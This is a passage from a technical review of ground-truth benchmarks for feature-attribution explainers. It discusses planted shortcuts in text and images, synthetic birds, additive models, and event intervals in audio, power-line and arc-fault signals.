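The same procedure works for text. Zhou and colleagues took 12,000 beer reviews, assigned them random labels, and changed every article to "the" in positive reviews and to "a" in negative ones. They trained a network with attention, a mechanism that combines words according to the weight it gives each one. Many researchers had read these weights as attributions. The network was right more than 97% of the time, so it must have used the articles, but they received only 8.6% of the attention, barely more than their 7.9% share of the words. One likely reason is that the network mixes information from neighbouring words before it applies attention. It can learn about an article through the word next to it, so the weight on a position doesn't measure how important the word there is.

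In another version, only the articles in one half of each review matched the label. The articles in the other half were decoys, set at random to all "a" or all "the". The researchers gave this task to rationale models, which select some words and then predict from those words alone. The models selected almost only articles, but many were decoys, especially in a model trained by reinforcement learning. A reader of such a rationale would wrongly conclude that the decoys had influenced the prediction.

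Zhou and colleagues recommend testing an explainer before using it on a real model, by training a model that must use a known feature and checking that the explainer finds it. This takes little compute for small classifiers. An explainer that fails the test is unlikely to be reliable on the real task, though one that passes might still miss a subtler feature.

### Planted names in a language model

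Random labels would destroy the task a language model normally performs, so researchers who work with language often use a looser protocol. Sarpong and Commey describe a version by Bastings and others, who insert shortcut words into the training texts, verify that the trained model uses them, and check whether explainers rank them near the top.

Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, tested explainers on GPT-2 in a similar way. They trained it to classify film reviews as positive or negative and planted one actor's name in positive reviews and another's in negative ones. The planted names appeared in about 0.3% of the 24,862 training reviews, which was enough to have a large effect:

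| Test reviews | Accuracy with original names | Accuracy with the name from the opposite class |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 84% | 54% |
| Negative | 70% | 33% |

When the names appeared in 1% of the training reviews, the model misclassified every test review that contained the wrong actor.

Eshuijs and colleagues then took 1,000 positive reviews and ran each explainer on two versions of every review, one with the actor from negative reviews and one with a random name. A good explainer should give the planted name a higher score than the random one. LIME and the researchers' own explainer both separated the two kinds of name better than Integrated Gradients did. Their explainer calculates scores from attention heads, the components that move information between words. It left a wider gap between the two groups of scores than LIME did, and it needs one run of the model, while LIME needed 3,000.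 However, the researchers designed it after finding which heads process these names, and they acknowledge that it may not work as well on other kinds of shortcut.

Because they kept the original labels, they couldn't use an accuracy bound. Their evidence that the model uses the names is a drop in accuracy averaged over reviews. In over half of the positive reviews, the model gave the right answer despite the planted name, and in some of them the name may have had little effect. An explainer that correctly gave the name a low score in those reviews would do worse on the test. The test also compares names only with other names, so an explainer isn't penalized for giving even higher scores to irrelevant words.

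A task can also be built so that one example in the prompt is decisive. *Can Input Attributions Explain Inductive Reasoning in In-Context Learning?* (2024) uses prompts in which every example but one fits two rules, and the remaining example fits only one of them. Turning two words into four, for example, fits both adding two and doubling, but turning three into five fits only adding two. If a model reliably answers by the right rule, it must be using the decisive example, whose position is known.

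### Removing known parts

A planted region shows where the attribution should fall, but not how much each part of the region should get. Researchers can measure this by removing a part and recording how much the output changes. In ordinary photographs, they have to put something in its place. If they use a black rectangle, which networks rarely see during training, the output may change because of the rectangle rather than what it hides.

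*FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) avoided this by drawing the birds on a computer. Each bird has a plain body and five parts: a beak, eyes, feet, a tail and wings. The parts come in several designs that allow 2,592 combinations, and the researchers picked 50 of these at random as species. To remove a beak, they redraw the scene without it, so the background appears where the beak was.

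The networks must also be trained on incomplete birds. The researchers randomly removed up to five parts from the birds in half of the 50,000 training images. When an incomplete bird fits several species, the training label gives each of them equal probability. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* likewise requires, in its definition of a faithful attribution, that the model's training covered the altered inputs that define the attribution, such as texts with masked words.

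The reference importance of each part is its occlusion score, which is how much the model's output drops without that part. Unlike the planted-feature test, this test doesn't need an accurate model, because the reference comes from the model's own responses.

Hesse and colleagues compared explainers with this reference by rank correlation, rescaled so that 1 is a perfect match and 0.5 means no correlation. They tested several explainers on three common image networks. One explainer, RISE, covers the image with many random masks and finds which pixels tend to be visible when the output is high.

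| Explainer | VGG16 | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| RISE | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.79 |
| Gradient multiplied by the input | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.51 |

Even the best score, 0.79, corresponds to a rank correlation of only 0.58. A different explainer came first on each network. When the researchers retrained networks, the scores changed by at most 0.03, so most of the larger gaps are probably real.

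### Redundant parts

This reference has the same weakness as occlusion in the "a or b" example, where removing either feature alone doesn't change the output. Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that the reference assumes a simplified model that processes each part separately, and that real networks needn't work this way. They defend the assumption by arguing that most explainers also score each feature separately.

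Redundancy is common in FunnyBirds. Changing one part of a bird gives 3 + 2 + 3 + 8 + 5 = 21 other combinations. With 50 species drawn at random from 2,592 combinations, the chance that none of a bird's 21 neighbours is also a species is about 67%. So for about two thirds of the species, any four parts are enough to identify the bird. An ideal classifier would stay certain if any one part was removed, and training encourages this because the labels give full probability to the only species that still fits. If importance is measured by the change in the classifier's probabilities, every part of such a bird would have an importance of zero.

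The researchers measured the output as a logit, the raw score that a network converts into a probability. A logit can fall while the probability stays close to 1, so the parts still get different reference scores. These differences are real, but they can come from surplus confidence that doesn't affect the decision, so a low correlation with them is not always a serious error.

Another of their scores handles redundancy better. For each species, they list the sets of parts that are sufficient to identify it, and compare the parts that an explainer selects with whichever sufficient set they overlap most:

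max over i of |P ∩ Pᵢ| / |Pᵢ|

where P is the explainer's selection and Pᵢ is the i-th sufficient set. An accurate classifier must use at least one of these sets, and the score doesn't require it to be any particular one. All the explainers scored between 0.74 and 0.96. An explainer could reach 1 by selecting everything, so the researchers pair this score with one that penalises the selection of irrelevant parts. Together with the low rank correlations, these results suggest that explainers can often find enough parts to identify a bird but are poor at ranking them.

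### Extending the method beyond photographs

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues adapted the method to black-and-white images, time series and tables in September 2026. For images, they turned the birds into silhouettes. Some species had differed only in colour, so they became identical, leaving 47 distinct species. Removing a wing means setting its pixels to zero.

The researchers made time series by tracing the outline of each silhouette and recording each point's distance from the centre, which gave sequences of up to 1,251 steps. They then removed parts from the image and retraced the outline. Cutting off a wing shortens the outline, however, so every later point would move to an earlier time step. The researchers kept the centre fixed to align the series, but this keeps only the distances comparable, not the time steps. Part of a wing's measured importance could therefore come from the shift.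 Other researchers avoid this problem by planting patterns directly in the signal.

The table has three features with values from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01. The label depends on whether

0.5 sin(πx₁/2) + 0.25 sin(πx₂/2) + 0.125 sin(πx₃/2)

exceeds 0.6. Removing a feature from a table would require a baseline, so the researchers lower it by one step instead and record the change in the network's output. The new row is one that the network could have met in training.

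They tested nine explainers in total, with five or six on each type of data. Three of these are new here. DeepLIFT compares each unit's activity with its activity at the baseline, T-SHAP computes Shapley values for windows of time steps, and LORE generates similar cases and fits a decision tree to them. The scores below are average similarities, which run from 0 to 1:

| Explainer | Silhouettes | Time series | Table |
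|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.38 | – | 0.98 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.38 | – | 0.64 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.38 | – | 0.64 |
| LIME | 0.29 | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.34 | 0.01 | 0.60 |
| RISE | 0.34 | 0.52 | – |
| T-SHAP, sliding windows | – | 0.42 | – |
| T-SHAP, regions of interest | – | 0.39 | – |
| LORE | – | – | 0.78 |

On the silhouettes, the ranking of methods depends on which score is used. LIME had the lowest similarity but the highest area under the ROC curve, at 0.93, while the gradient was at chance on the latter. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues explain that LIME and KernelSHAP divided the image into regions before scoring it, which separated the bird from the background. This helped them locate the bird but not identify which of its parts mattered. Individual scores also varied widely. The gradient's similarity had a mean of 0.38 and a standard deviation of 0.43, so many of its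 scores must have been close to 0 or 1.

KernelSHAP probably scored 0.01 on time series because of how the researchers set it up. They treated each of up to 1,251 time steps as a separate feature, although the reference concerns long stretches of time steps, and they used a small set of background signals to save computation.

The gradient's score of 0.98 on the table looks like a clear win. But the reference there is the change in output after a step of 0.01, and for a small step

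f(x) − f(x with xⱼ lowered by 0.01) ≈ 0.01 × ∂f/∂xⱼ

which is the gradient multiplied by a constant. Rescaling the scores to add up to 1 removes the constant, so the test compares the gradient with something very close to itself. In the earlier example of f = 3a + b at (2, 5), this reference would divide the importance between a and b as 75% and 25%. The contributions from a baseline of zero, (6, 5), divide it as 55% and 45%, and would have a similarity of 0.80. Integrated Gradients computes those contributions correctly and would still lose to the gradient by a wide margin.

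The bird images have the same problem in another form, because an explainer that removed one part at a time and reported the drop in the output would score perfectly by definition. These references are correct about the effect of a particular change, so someone who wants to know that effect can use them to rank explainers. But the low scores of the other explainers in the table don't show that those explainers misdescribe the network.

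### Additive models

If a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then each function gives that feature's contribution. In 2021, Riccardo Guidotti built synthetic models of known form and used the gradient as the reference explanation. Carmichael and Scheirer (2021), in *A Framework for Evaluating Post Hoc Feature-Additive Explainers*, object that the gradient can have the opposite sign to the contribution, as in model B, described earlier.

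They instead use the terms themselves. The model has the form

F(x) = C₁ + C₂ + … + Cₘ

where each Cⱼ is a function of one or more features, and the reference explanation is the list of its terms' values. Each term can be as complicated as one likes, and can even be a neural network.

Some terms involve several features, whereas most explainers give one score per feature. For example, if F = x₁ + x₂x₃, the terms at (2, 3, 4) are 2 and 12. Dividing the 12 between x₂ and x₃ would require a convention, so Carmichael and Scheirer compare the explainer's score for x₁ with 2, and the sum of its scores for x₂ and x₃ with 12. If two terms share a feature, they put all the features of both terms into one group. Comparing sums is fair to explainers with different conventions, but scores of 100 and −88 for x₂ and x₃ would count as perfect.

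Explainers also measure contributions from different starting points, so their scores must be converted before the comparison. For f = 3a + b at a = 2 and b = 5, SHAP gives scores of (3, 4) if both features average 1. Adding the average contributions, 3 and 1, converts these scores to (6, 5). LIME gives the slopes (3, 1), and multiplying them by the feature values also gives (6, 5).

In *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?*, Carmichael and Scheirer (2023) applied the test to 2,000 randomly generated formulas and to models trained on real datasets. They tested LIME, SHAP, partial dependence plots, MAPLE (which uses a forest of decision trees to choose the examples for a local linear fit), and SHAPR (a version of SHAP that takes correlations into account). On the formulas, all of them did worse as the number of features and interactions grew. LIME failed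 to produce explanations for many of the harder formulas, which made it appear to improve with more features.

The models trained on real data were either neural networks or generalized additive models, which add up smooth curves. The error below is the cosine distance between the explainer's contributions and the correct ones. It is 0 if the two point in the same direction and 1 if they are at right angles.

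| Data and model | Partial dependence | LIME | MAPLE | SHAP | SHAPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| House prices, smooth curves | 0.340 | 0.709 | 0.652 | 0.001 | 0.111 |
| House prices, neural network | 0.278 | 0.182 | 0.431 | 0.001 | 0.209 |
| COMPAS, smooth curves | 0.821 | 0.781 | 0.863 | 0.000 | – |
| COMPAS, neural network | 0.328 | 0.062 | 0.274 | 0.001 | – |
| Credit applications, smooth curves | 0.795 | 0.949 | 0.962 | 0.003 | – |
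| Credit applications, neural network | 0.761 | 0.193 | 0.270 | 0.001 | – |
| Handwritten digits, neural network | 0.660 | 0.253 | 0.318 | 0.049 | 0.175 |

The mathematics predicts SHAP's near-zero errors. When each term has one feature, Shapley values are the terms minus their averages, and the conversion adds the averages back, so any remaining error comes from estimating Shapley values from samples. The conversion also helps SHAP somewhat by using the true average contributions, which are unknown for an ordinary model. This can't be the only reason for SHAP's lead, since SHAPR received the same correction and did much worse.

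SHAPR's weakness, which Carmichael and Scheirer call surprising, comes at least partly from a difference in convention. SHAPR gives a feature credit for what it reveals about other features, and the reference explanation used here doesn't.

LIME's errors have a different cause. Suppose a model contains the term a², and a is 3. The term contributes 9, but a straight line fitted close to that point has a slope of about 6, which implies a contribution of 6 × 3 = 18. LIME gets the slope right but the contribution wrong, so people who read its scores as contributions will make large mistakes whenever the model is strongly curved.

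Some of the errors may come from the reference, since the same sum can be split into terms in different ways. For example, writing 3a + b as (3a + 1) + (b − 1) changes the correct contributions at (2, 5) from (6, 5) to (7, 4) without changing the model. Adding back the average term keeps this choice from affecting SHAP's score. Multiplying slopes by values doesn't account for the constant, so LIME and MAPLE could score worse because of which term contains it. The change in a term between two inputs doesn't depend on the constant, so it is a safer reference.

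In these tests, an explainer's scores could add up to roughly the right output but still divide it wrongly among the features. Carmichael and Scheirer also argue that an explainer that fails on additive models should not be expected to succeed on ordinary networks, which have more interactions. This is reasonable for an explainer meant to report contributions. Success on additive models is less informative, because the test can't check explainers on most deep networks. In those networks, one interaction can involve every feature, which puts all the features in a single group, so any explainer whose scores add up to the output gets a perfect result.

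## When the correct explanation is the time of an event

Some tasks have a reference explanation because of what their labels mean. The label "a dog barks" refers to an event at a particular time, and anyone who listens to the recording can note when the bark starts and ends. The stretch of signal between those two points is the event interval. Whether an explanation that points elsewhere is actually wrong depends on assumptions about the data, the model and the explainer.

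### The argument from event intervals

Suppose a dog barks between seconds 4 and 5 of a ten-second recording. A detector correctly outputs "bark", and an explainer highlights second 8. The argument that the explainer has made an error rests on four premises:

1. The label means that the event occurs somewhere in the recording.
2. The event occupies a known interval.
3. Nothing outside the interval carries information about the label.
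4. The detector succeeds by detecting the event.

If all four hold, the detector ignores any sound at second 8. A substantial score for an ignored feature is an error whether the explainer measures sensitivity or contribution.

Premise 3 has to exclude both shortcuts and suppressor variables. Let Y be the label, X_in the sound inside the interval and X_out the sound outside it. X_out must be independent of Y, or it could serve as a shortcut, as traffic noise could if people mostly recorded dogs in the street. X_out must also be useless to someone who already knows X_in:

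P(Y | X_in, X_out) = P(Y | X_in)

Sound outside the event could be a suppressor, which doesn't indicate whether the event occurred but still helps a model detect it. For example, a hum may be equally common in recordings with and without dogs, but a detector can measure the hum in the quiet seconds and subtract it from the bark.

We still need premise 4 because a model can also use accidental patterns that carry no real information, as the linear classifiers trained on pure noise did.

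The argument also requires a baseline that contains no event. A dog could bark at any time, so the detector has to cover the whole recording, and second 8 has no effect on its output only because nothing there sounds like a bark. Suppose a recording is divided into two halves, with a bark only in the first, and the detector outputs 1 if there is a bark anywhere. With silence as the baseline, the Shapley values are (1, 0), as the argument predicts. If the baseline is instead a recording with a bark only in its second half, filling in the second half from it adds a bark, and the Shapley values become (1/2, −1/2). The −1/2 is correct, because the quiet second half contains one bark fewer than the baseline's. An explainer that fills in missing moments from training recordings can therefore correctly give nonzero scores to moments outside the interval.

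A correct explanation need not score every moment inside the interval highly, because the detector may recognise a bark from its first tenth of a second or need only one of several barks. The interval therefore justifies penalising attribution outside it, but not low scores inside it. Relevance mass accuracy fits this well, but intersection over union and the area under the ROC curve also penalise an explainer for low scores in part of the interval.

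### A benchmark for sound

In *Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models*, Bolaños, Pepino and colleagues (2025) tested explainers on tasks of this kind. They used event intervals as a stand-in for the correct explanation, which assumes that the important information lies only inside the interval and that every part of the interval is important. They found the first assumption reasonable for their tasks but the second unlikely to hold.

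| Task | Model | Source of the intervals | Recordings explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect the word "little" in read speech | Small network on top of wav2vec 2.0, a pretrained speech network | Software that aligns a transcript with the audio | 50 |
| Detect speech | Audio Spectrogram Transformer, which recognises 527 kinds of sound | Human annotators | 71 |
| Detect music | The same | Human annotators | 52 |
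| Detect dog sounds | The same | Human annotators | 44 |
| Count the kick-drum hits in a sequence of ten drum hits | Similar to the word detector, with an added layer that processes the sequence in order | Known from how the researchers built the sequences | 50 |

The speech, music and dog recordings come from AudioSet, a large collection of labelled sounds. The word detector was right 82% of the time and the drum counter 97%. Bolaños and colleagues explained only recordings that contained the event and that the model had classified correctly. For AudioSet, they kept only the half with the highest scores for the target sound.

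To explain a prediction, they cut the recording into 100-millisecond segments and made about 3,000 altered copies. In each copy they masked blocks of one, three or five segments until they had covered 20%, 30% or 40% of the recording. They ran the model on every copy and recorded the log-odds of the original prediction, log(P / (1 − P)), where P is the probability the model gave that prediction. They then fitted a simpler model, called a surrogate, to predict the log-odds from the list of masked segments.

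They compared three surrogates. The first was an ordinary linear regression, which makes the method a variant of LIME. The second was KernelSHAP's weighted linear regression, but without the requirement that it reproduce the model's output for a fully masked recording, because that requirement made the results much worse. The third was a random forest, which averages many decision trees. A segment's score is its weight in the linear surrogates and, in the forest, how much the trees gain by splitting on it. The researchers masked segments with either silence or noise, which gave six explainers.

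The agreement score was the area under the ROC curve, averaged over recordings. A segment counted as inside the event if the two overlapped by more than 90 milliseconds, and as outside if they didn't overlap at all. The score excluded all other segments.

All six explainers scored well above chance on every task, and all came close to 1 for the word "little". Random forests did best on all five tasks. Bolaños and colleagues suggest that linear surrogates can't capture how segments interact. This is plausible, because a recording with two barks still contains a bark when either one is masked, and a sum of separate effects can't represent that.

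The best way to mask a segment also varied, with noise working better for the drums and silence for the AudioSet sounds. One model handled all three AudioSet tasks, so the researchers suspect that the best choice depends on the model. In *GRAIL*, a method for explaining predictions from time series, Menadjiev, Shen and colleagues (2026) note that signals in general have no standard "off" state, and that the value an explainer substitutes often dominates the explanation.

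The near-perfect scores for "little" are evidence that the model relied on the word and that the explainers located it, since the score would almost certainly have been lower if either were false. Bolaños and colleagues also conclude that the model needs the whole word to tell it apart from other words. The evidence for this is weaker, because a spoken "little" lasts perhaps a third of a second. Only two or three segments would then lie inside it, and the score ignores the segments at its edges.

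One practical use of explainers is to find out when events happen. If a model is trained only on the labels "contains the word" and "doesn't contain the word", an explainer can use it to estimate when the word occurs in a recording. These times are expensive to get from human annotators, but the explainer must run the model thousands of times for each recording.

The ranking of the explainers is less certain than the overall success. Each task had between 44 and 71 recordings and a single model.

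### When only part of the interval matters

A kick drum is loudest when the pedal hits it and then fades quickly, so much of each event interval is nearly silent. A correct explainer may give this silence a score of zero and lose points for it.

The size of the loss is easy to work out. Suppose a fraction q of the interval matters to the model, and the explainer gives that part high scores and everything else zero. The part that matters ranks above everything outside the interval, and the rest ties with it. The area under the ROC curve is then

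q + (1 − q)/2 = (1 + q)/2

which is 0.67 if a third of the interval matters. An explainer that wrongly spread its scores over the whole drum hit would get 1.

To check whether this had distorted their results, Bolaños and colleagues gradually removed the end of each interval from the calculation. With only the first 0.25 seconds left, the best explainer's score rose to nearly 1, and the six explainers stayed in the same order. They think this suggests that intervals can rank explainers as long as the important part is somewhere inside, though they want this confirmed with other models and data.

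Neither version of the test would have penalized an explainer for spreading its scores over the silent tails. Removing those moments meant they no longer counted as either inside or outside the event. Counting them as outside could detect this kind of error, and is reasonable for drums because the researchers know where the energy is.

Counting also doesn't fully satisfy premise 3, because the hits that aren't kicks carry information about the label. The label "three kicks" means that exactly three of the ten hits are kicks, so replacing a snare with a kick would change the right answer to four. The benchmark still works because its explainers mask segments, and silencing a snare leaves three kicks. But an explainer that compared the sequence with other drum sequences could correctly highlight the snares and still score badly.

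The researchers also computed a reference-free score for the same explanations by masking the highest-ranked 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of segments and measuring how much the model's score fell. At every percentage, the results followed a very different pattern from the agreement scores. On the drums, SHAP was the best method by the reference-free score and the worst by agreement with the intervals.

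The order of the explainers didn't change when the researchers removed the tails of the kicks from the intervals, so the tails can't be why SHAP came last. With the tails included, an explainer that marked only the beginning of each kick could do well when the top segments were masked and still lose points for ignoring the rest. The mismatch may arise because masking rewards explainers for finding suppressors, as Haufe and Wilming's groups have argued. Time-series researchers have seen similar mismatches before. Löffler and colleagues computed six quality scores for explanations, one of them based on location, and found almost no correlation between any two.

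### Planting the event

Few datasets record when events happen, so researchers often add an event of their own. The package xaitimesynth, which Baer wrote to spare each research group from programming this again, builds every time series as

x = n + f

where n is a background, such as noise, a random walk or a seasonal pattern, and f is a feature that belongs to one class. The feature is zero outside a chosen window, and the package saves the window as the reference.

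In Baer's example, each series has 100 steps of random noise. Series in one class also contain a single smooth pulse, and those in the other contain a rapid oscillation. Either feature lasts 30 steps and can start anywhere. With several sensors, each can have its own background and feature, and the user can make the features occur at the same time.

Baer warns that the process can accidentally create other differences between the classes, such as in their averages or amounts of variation, and that a model may use those instead of the planted feature.

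Standardisation, a routine step that Baer's example also includes, can easily cause this. Suppose we standardise each series separately, by subtracting its own mean and dividing by its own standard deviation. If the pulse averages 1.5 over its 30 steps, it raises the mean of the whole series by 0.45, and subtracting that mean lowers the other 70 steps by the same amount. The oscillation completes three full cycles and averages zero, so its background doesn't shift. The average of 70 noise values varies by only about 0.12, so a network could now distinguish the classes without using the window. An explainer that highlighted the background would then be correct but score poorly. Using one mean and one standard deviation for the whole dataset avoids the problem.

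### Disturbances on a power line

Mains voltage should be a regular sine wave, so engineers can define an event as a departure from it. In a sag, for example, the voltage drops for a while, and in a swell it rises. Researchers who simulate these power quality disturbances know when each one starts and ends.

Power engineers were early users of this reference. According to Research in Estonia's *can we trust decisions made by artificial intelligence* (2022), Juri Belikov, Ram Machlev and others developed an explainability score for each combination of explainer and classifier. In *Post-Hoc Uncertainty-Aware Explanations for Deployed Power Quality Disturbance Classifiers via Laplace Approximation*, Chen, Yu and Muttaqi (2026) credit Machlev's group with finding that occlusion gave the most physically consistent explanations of these classifiers.

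Their own work shows a difficulty with mixed events. They took a trained network and drew slightly different sets of parameters that fitted the training data about equally well. Three of the resulting networks correctly classified a signal as "flicker and sag", flicker being a repeated fluctuation in the voltage. The networks' occlusion maps differed on whether the sag, the flicker or both had determined the answer, but each map could be correct about its own network. An interval covering both disturbances can't be used to check whether an explainer has found the right one.

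Chen and colleagues also combined the maps of many such networks by keeping mainly what nearly all of them marked. The combined maps located distinctive events such as sags and brief oscillations more precisely, but results for other disturbances varied by type. In *A Unified Framework for Uncertainty-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, the average occlusion map of several separately trained networks matched the disturbance intervals better than the map of a single network, though results again varied by type.

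Whether the averaged map is a better explanation depends on which model makes the predictions. Occlusion subtracts one output from another, so the average of several networks' occlusion maps is exactly the occlusion map of their averaged output. If a power company uses that averaged output to classify, the averaged map describes its classifier correctly. If it uses only one of the networks, the averaged map can match the time of the event more closely than that network's own map but describe the network less accurately.

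### Electrical arcs

An arc is a discharge across a small gap, for instance in a damaged wire, and it can start a fire. Wang, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight Ac Arc Fault Diagnosis via Fourier Transform Inspired Multi-frequency Neural Network*, produced real arcs in a laboratory by connecting an arc generator to appliances such as lamps, kettles, vacuum cleaners and microwave ovens on a 220-volt, 50-hertz supply. They varied the gap between 0.5 and 3 millimetres. Arcs started at random times and lasted less than half a second. The researchers recorded five seconds of current and voltage in each experiment and cut the recordings into 50-millisecond slices.

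Such a slice is much shorter than many arcs. If an arc lasts for the whole slice, every moment in the slice is part of the event, so comparing an explanation with the interval can't show that the explanation is wrong. A useful reference has to mark something shorter than the slice.

The physics of arcs provides a reference for the correct explanation. Alternating current at 50 hertz passes through zero every 10 milliseconds. An arc goes out at that point and takes a moment to reignite, so the current stays near zero briefly, which creates a flat "shoulder" in the curve. Wang and colleagues treat these shoulders as the features a diagnosis model should find. They describe the shoulder as a key feature for resistive loads, which include lamps and kettles, so the reference applies to a limited range of appliances. The normal current of some other appliances, such as vacuum cleaners and dimmers,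 can resemble that of an arc.

They used occlusion to compare eight networks on a noisy arc signal, replacing 200 samples at a time with zeros. The table lists how many arc features each network's map highlighted and the network's accuracy at the same noise level and at a much higher one.

| Network | Features highlighted | Accuracy, same noise | Accuracy, heavy noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| MFNN (the researchers' own) | 4 | 100% | 96.5% |
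| CNN-LSTM | 3 | 100% | 91.9% |
| LCNN | 2 | 99.9% | 82.0% |
| ArcNN | 1 | 99.3% | 90.9% |
| ArcNet | 1 | 99.6% | 88.5% |
| Transformer | 1 | 99.7% | 86.7% |
| Autoencoder | 1 | 99.4% | 86.0% |
| BLS | 1 | 98.2% | 80.2% |

Networks that highlighted one shoulder were almost as accurate as those that highlighted several, which confirms that a model doesn't need to use the whole event. Wang and colleagues argue that networks with more features should generalise better. The two networks with the most features coped best with heavy noise, but LCNN, which had two features, did worse than four of the five networks that had only one.

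The counts are uncertain. Occlusion misses redundant features, so if a network needs only one of the shoulders, occlusion would highlight none of them. Zero is also an awkward baseline, because a stretch of zero current looks like a very long flat shoulder. Each covered stretch is 200 samples, or 10 milliseconds at this sampling rate, which is also the gap between zero crossings. Every stretch therefore includes a place where a shoulder could be, so the maps can show which half-cycle mattered but not whether it mattered because of the shoulder.

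Wang and colleagues read the number of features from the colours of the maps. In separate work, the same group proposed a numerical score for arc-fault explanations, called a soft evaluation indicator.

### Shortcuts outside the interval

Accuracy alone can't establish premise 4. In the arc data, for example, neighbouring slices share half of their samples. If the researchers assigned slices to the training and test sets at random, a network could score well partly by recognising recordings from the training set.

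Bolaños and colleagues deliberately created a shortcut in recordings of emotional speech by adding a cough at a random point in every utterance labelled "happy". A model trained on the original recordings identified happy speech with an area under the ROC curve of 0.761. With the coughs, this rose to 0.943, so the model must have been using them. The random forest explainer that masked with silence located the coughs with an average agreement score of 0.92.

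They also show explanations of one utterance for both models. The cough was the most important part for the model trained with coughs. For the model trained on the original speech, the most important word was "great", followed by "right", "fully approve" and "wonderful". The cough had a little importance for this model too, perhaps because its training data contained very few coughs.

The researchers used the cough as the reference in this test because they knew about it. If they had used the cheerful words as the event interval, the same explanations would have scored badly even though they were correct. Löffler and colleagues warn that any score based on where people expect the important part to be can hide a shortcut in this way.

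We can check for shortcuts without an explainer. The simplest test is to silence the interval and run the model again. If it still outputs "bark", something outside the interval is enough to produce that answer. A second test is to move the bark into a recording without one, which should change the answer from "no bark" to "bark".

A more thorough test is to train a new model on recordings with the intervals cut out. If the new model can't beat chance on fresh recordings, the remaining sound probably contains no usable shortcut. The researchers must also make cuts of the same lengths in the recordings without the event, or the gaps will reveal the label. This test can't detect suppressors, because they are useful only together with the event.

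### Context that helps to identify the event

Premise 3 is almost never strictly true of natural speech, because a word can often be predicted from its neighbours. "Little", for example, often comes between "a" and "bit". If a speaker mumbles "little", a good model might identify it partly from the words around it, and an explainer would be right to highlight them. The near-perfect agreement scores suggest that this mattered little in the 50 recordings that Bolaños and colleagues used, but those came from the clean portion of a collection of audiobooks, and the same reference could fail on telephone calls.

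An event may also be impossible to define without the signal around it. A reading of 150 volts is a sag on a 220-volt line and a swell on a 110-volt line. If a dataset mixes recordings made at different scales, a classifier can recognise a sag only by comparing it with the normal cycles before or after. Those cycles are then part of the evidence, even though they fall outside the disturbance interval. The photographs with dimmed centres had the same problem.

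In medicine, some of the evidence may lie outside the signal. Menadjiev and colleagues describe how cardiologists diagnose an enlarged left heart chamber from an electrocardiogram. The main sign is the voltage of the QRS complex, the sharp spike in each heartbeat, which a cardiologist can locate exactly. But the voltage that counts as abnormal depends on the patient's sex and age. If the reference explanation contained only QRS intervals, any score for age would count as a mistake. The researchers' method therefore scores the patient's age and sex on the same scale as the parts of the heartbeat.

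Some events also have early signs. A machine may vibrate for a minute before a part breaks, and a detector that responds to the vibration is using real evidence. An evaluator could start the interval a minute earlier so that highlighting the vibration counts as correct, but this also makes the test easier to pass, because a random highlight is more likely to fall inside a longer interval.

### Uncertain edges

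The start and end of an event are often a matter of judgement. When a bark echoes or music fades out, two annotators will mark the end at different times.

Leaving out the segments at the edge, as Bolaños and colleagues do, gives some protection against annotators' timing errors. A segment that contains none of the event counts as inside only if the annotator extends the interval by more than 90 milliseconds, and a segment wholly within the event counts as outside only if the annotator cuts the interval short by at least 100 milliseconds. Smaller errors can only move segments into or out of the group excluded from the score. Larger errors would matter little for a piece of music lasting several seconds, but an error of 200 milliseconds could make most of the reference wrong for a word that covers two or three segments.

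The explainer can blur the edges too. Chen and colleagues' occlusion method covers 64 samples at a time, which is one full cycle of the voltage, or 20 milliseconds. A shorter window would cover only part of a cycle, mixing the effect of the disturbance with the effect of where the window cuts the cycle. Each sample's score is the average over all the windows that cover it. If a disturbance lasts 2.5 milliseconds, or 8 samples, a window that overlaps it can extend up to 63 samples beyond it on either side. The highlighted stretch can therefore be 8 + 63 + 63 = 134 samples long, or about 42 milliseconds. Most of that stretch lies outside the disturbance, even though the model may depend only on the disturbance.

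An evaluator should therefore allow a margin around the interval that matches the explainer's resolution, or report how much of the error lies within one window of the interval's edge. Relevance mass accuracy would count a highlight 10 milliseconds from a brief disturbance the same as one half a second away, although the first may reflect a limit of the method and the second is probably a real error.

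Long events have the opposite problem. If harmonic distortion affects an entire recording, every attribution falls inside the interval, so even a useless explainer gets a perfect mass accuracy score.

### Predictions of "no event"

When a detector correctly outputs "no bark", the recording has no interval for the explanation to identify. The area under the ROC curve is undefined because no segment is inside such an interval, and relevance mass accuracy is zero for any attribution with a positive total. Bolaños and colleagues leave these recordings out. The same problem arises with classifiers for power disturbances, which usually include a class for an undisturbed signal.

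Even with no bark to locate, the model's answer depends on the absence of a bark at every moment, and adding one anywhere would change the answer. Masking can't reveal this because it only removes sound, and there is no bark to remove. An explainer could correctly return zero everywhere if the baseline is silence, or negative scores across the whole recording if the baseline is recordings of barks.

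Highlighting one moment isn't necessarily wrong, even if the event being detected never occurred. If a door squeaks at second 3 and sounds a little like a dog, the squeak may raise the detector's probability of a bark from 1% to 20%. An explainer that highlights the squeak is then showing a real effect on the output.

One way around the problem is to give every class its own event, as Baer's package does. Each series then contains either a pulse or an oscillation, and both have a window. But a network with two classes needs to detect only one of these events. It could learn to recognise the pulse and output "oscillation" whenever it finds none, just as the image classifiers could treat a missing watermark as a sign of the other class. The window around the oscillation would then not be a correct reference. Before using that window, a researcher could remove the oscillation from some test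 series and check that the network's confidence in that class falls. Reporting agreement scores separately for each class would also help, since an average can hide that only one class has a reliable reference.

Wrong predictions raise a similar difficulty. If the detector outputs "bark" for the squeaking door, the squeak is the correct explanation, but no annotator would have marked it as an event. If the detector misses a real bark, annotators will have marked the interval, but the model may not have used anything in it. Bolaños and colleagues exclude wrong predictions because a model that gets the answer wrong may be using information outside the reference. An explainer that scores well on correct detections therefore may not explain false alarms well.

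## When the correct explanation is the cause of a fault

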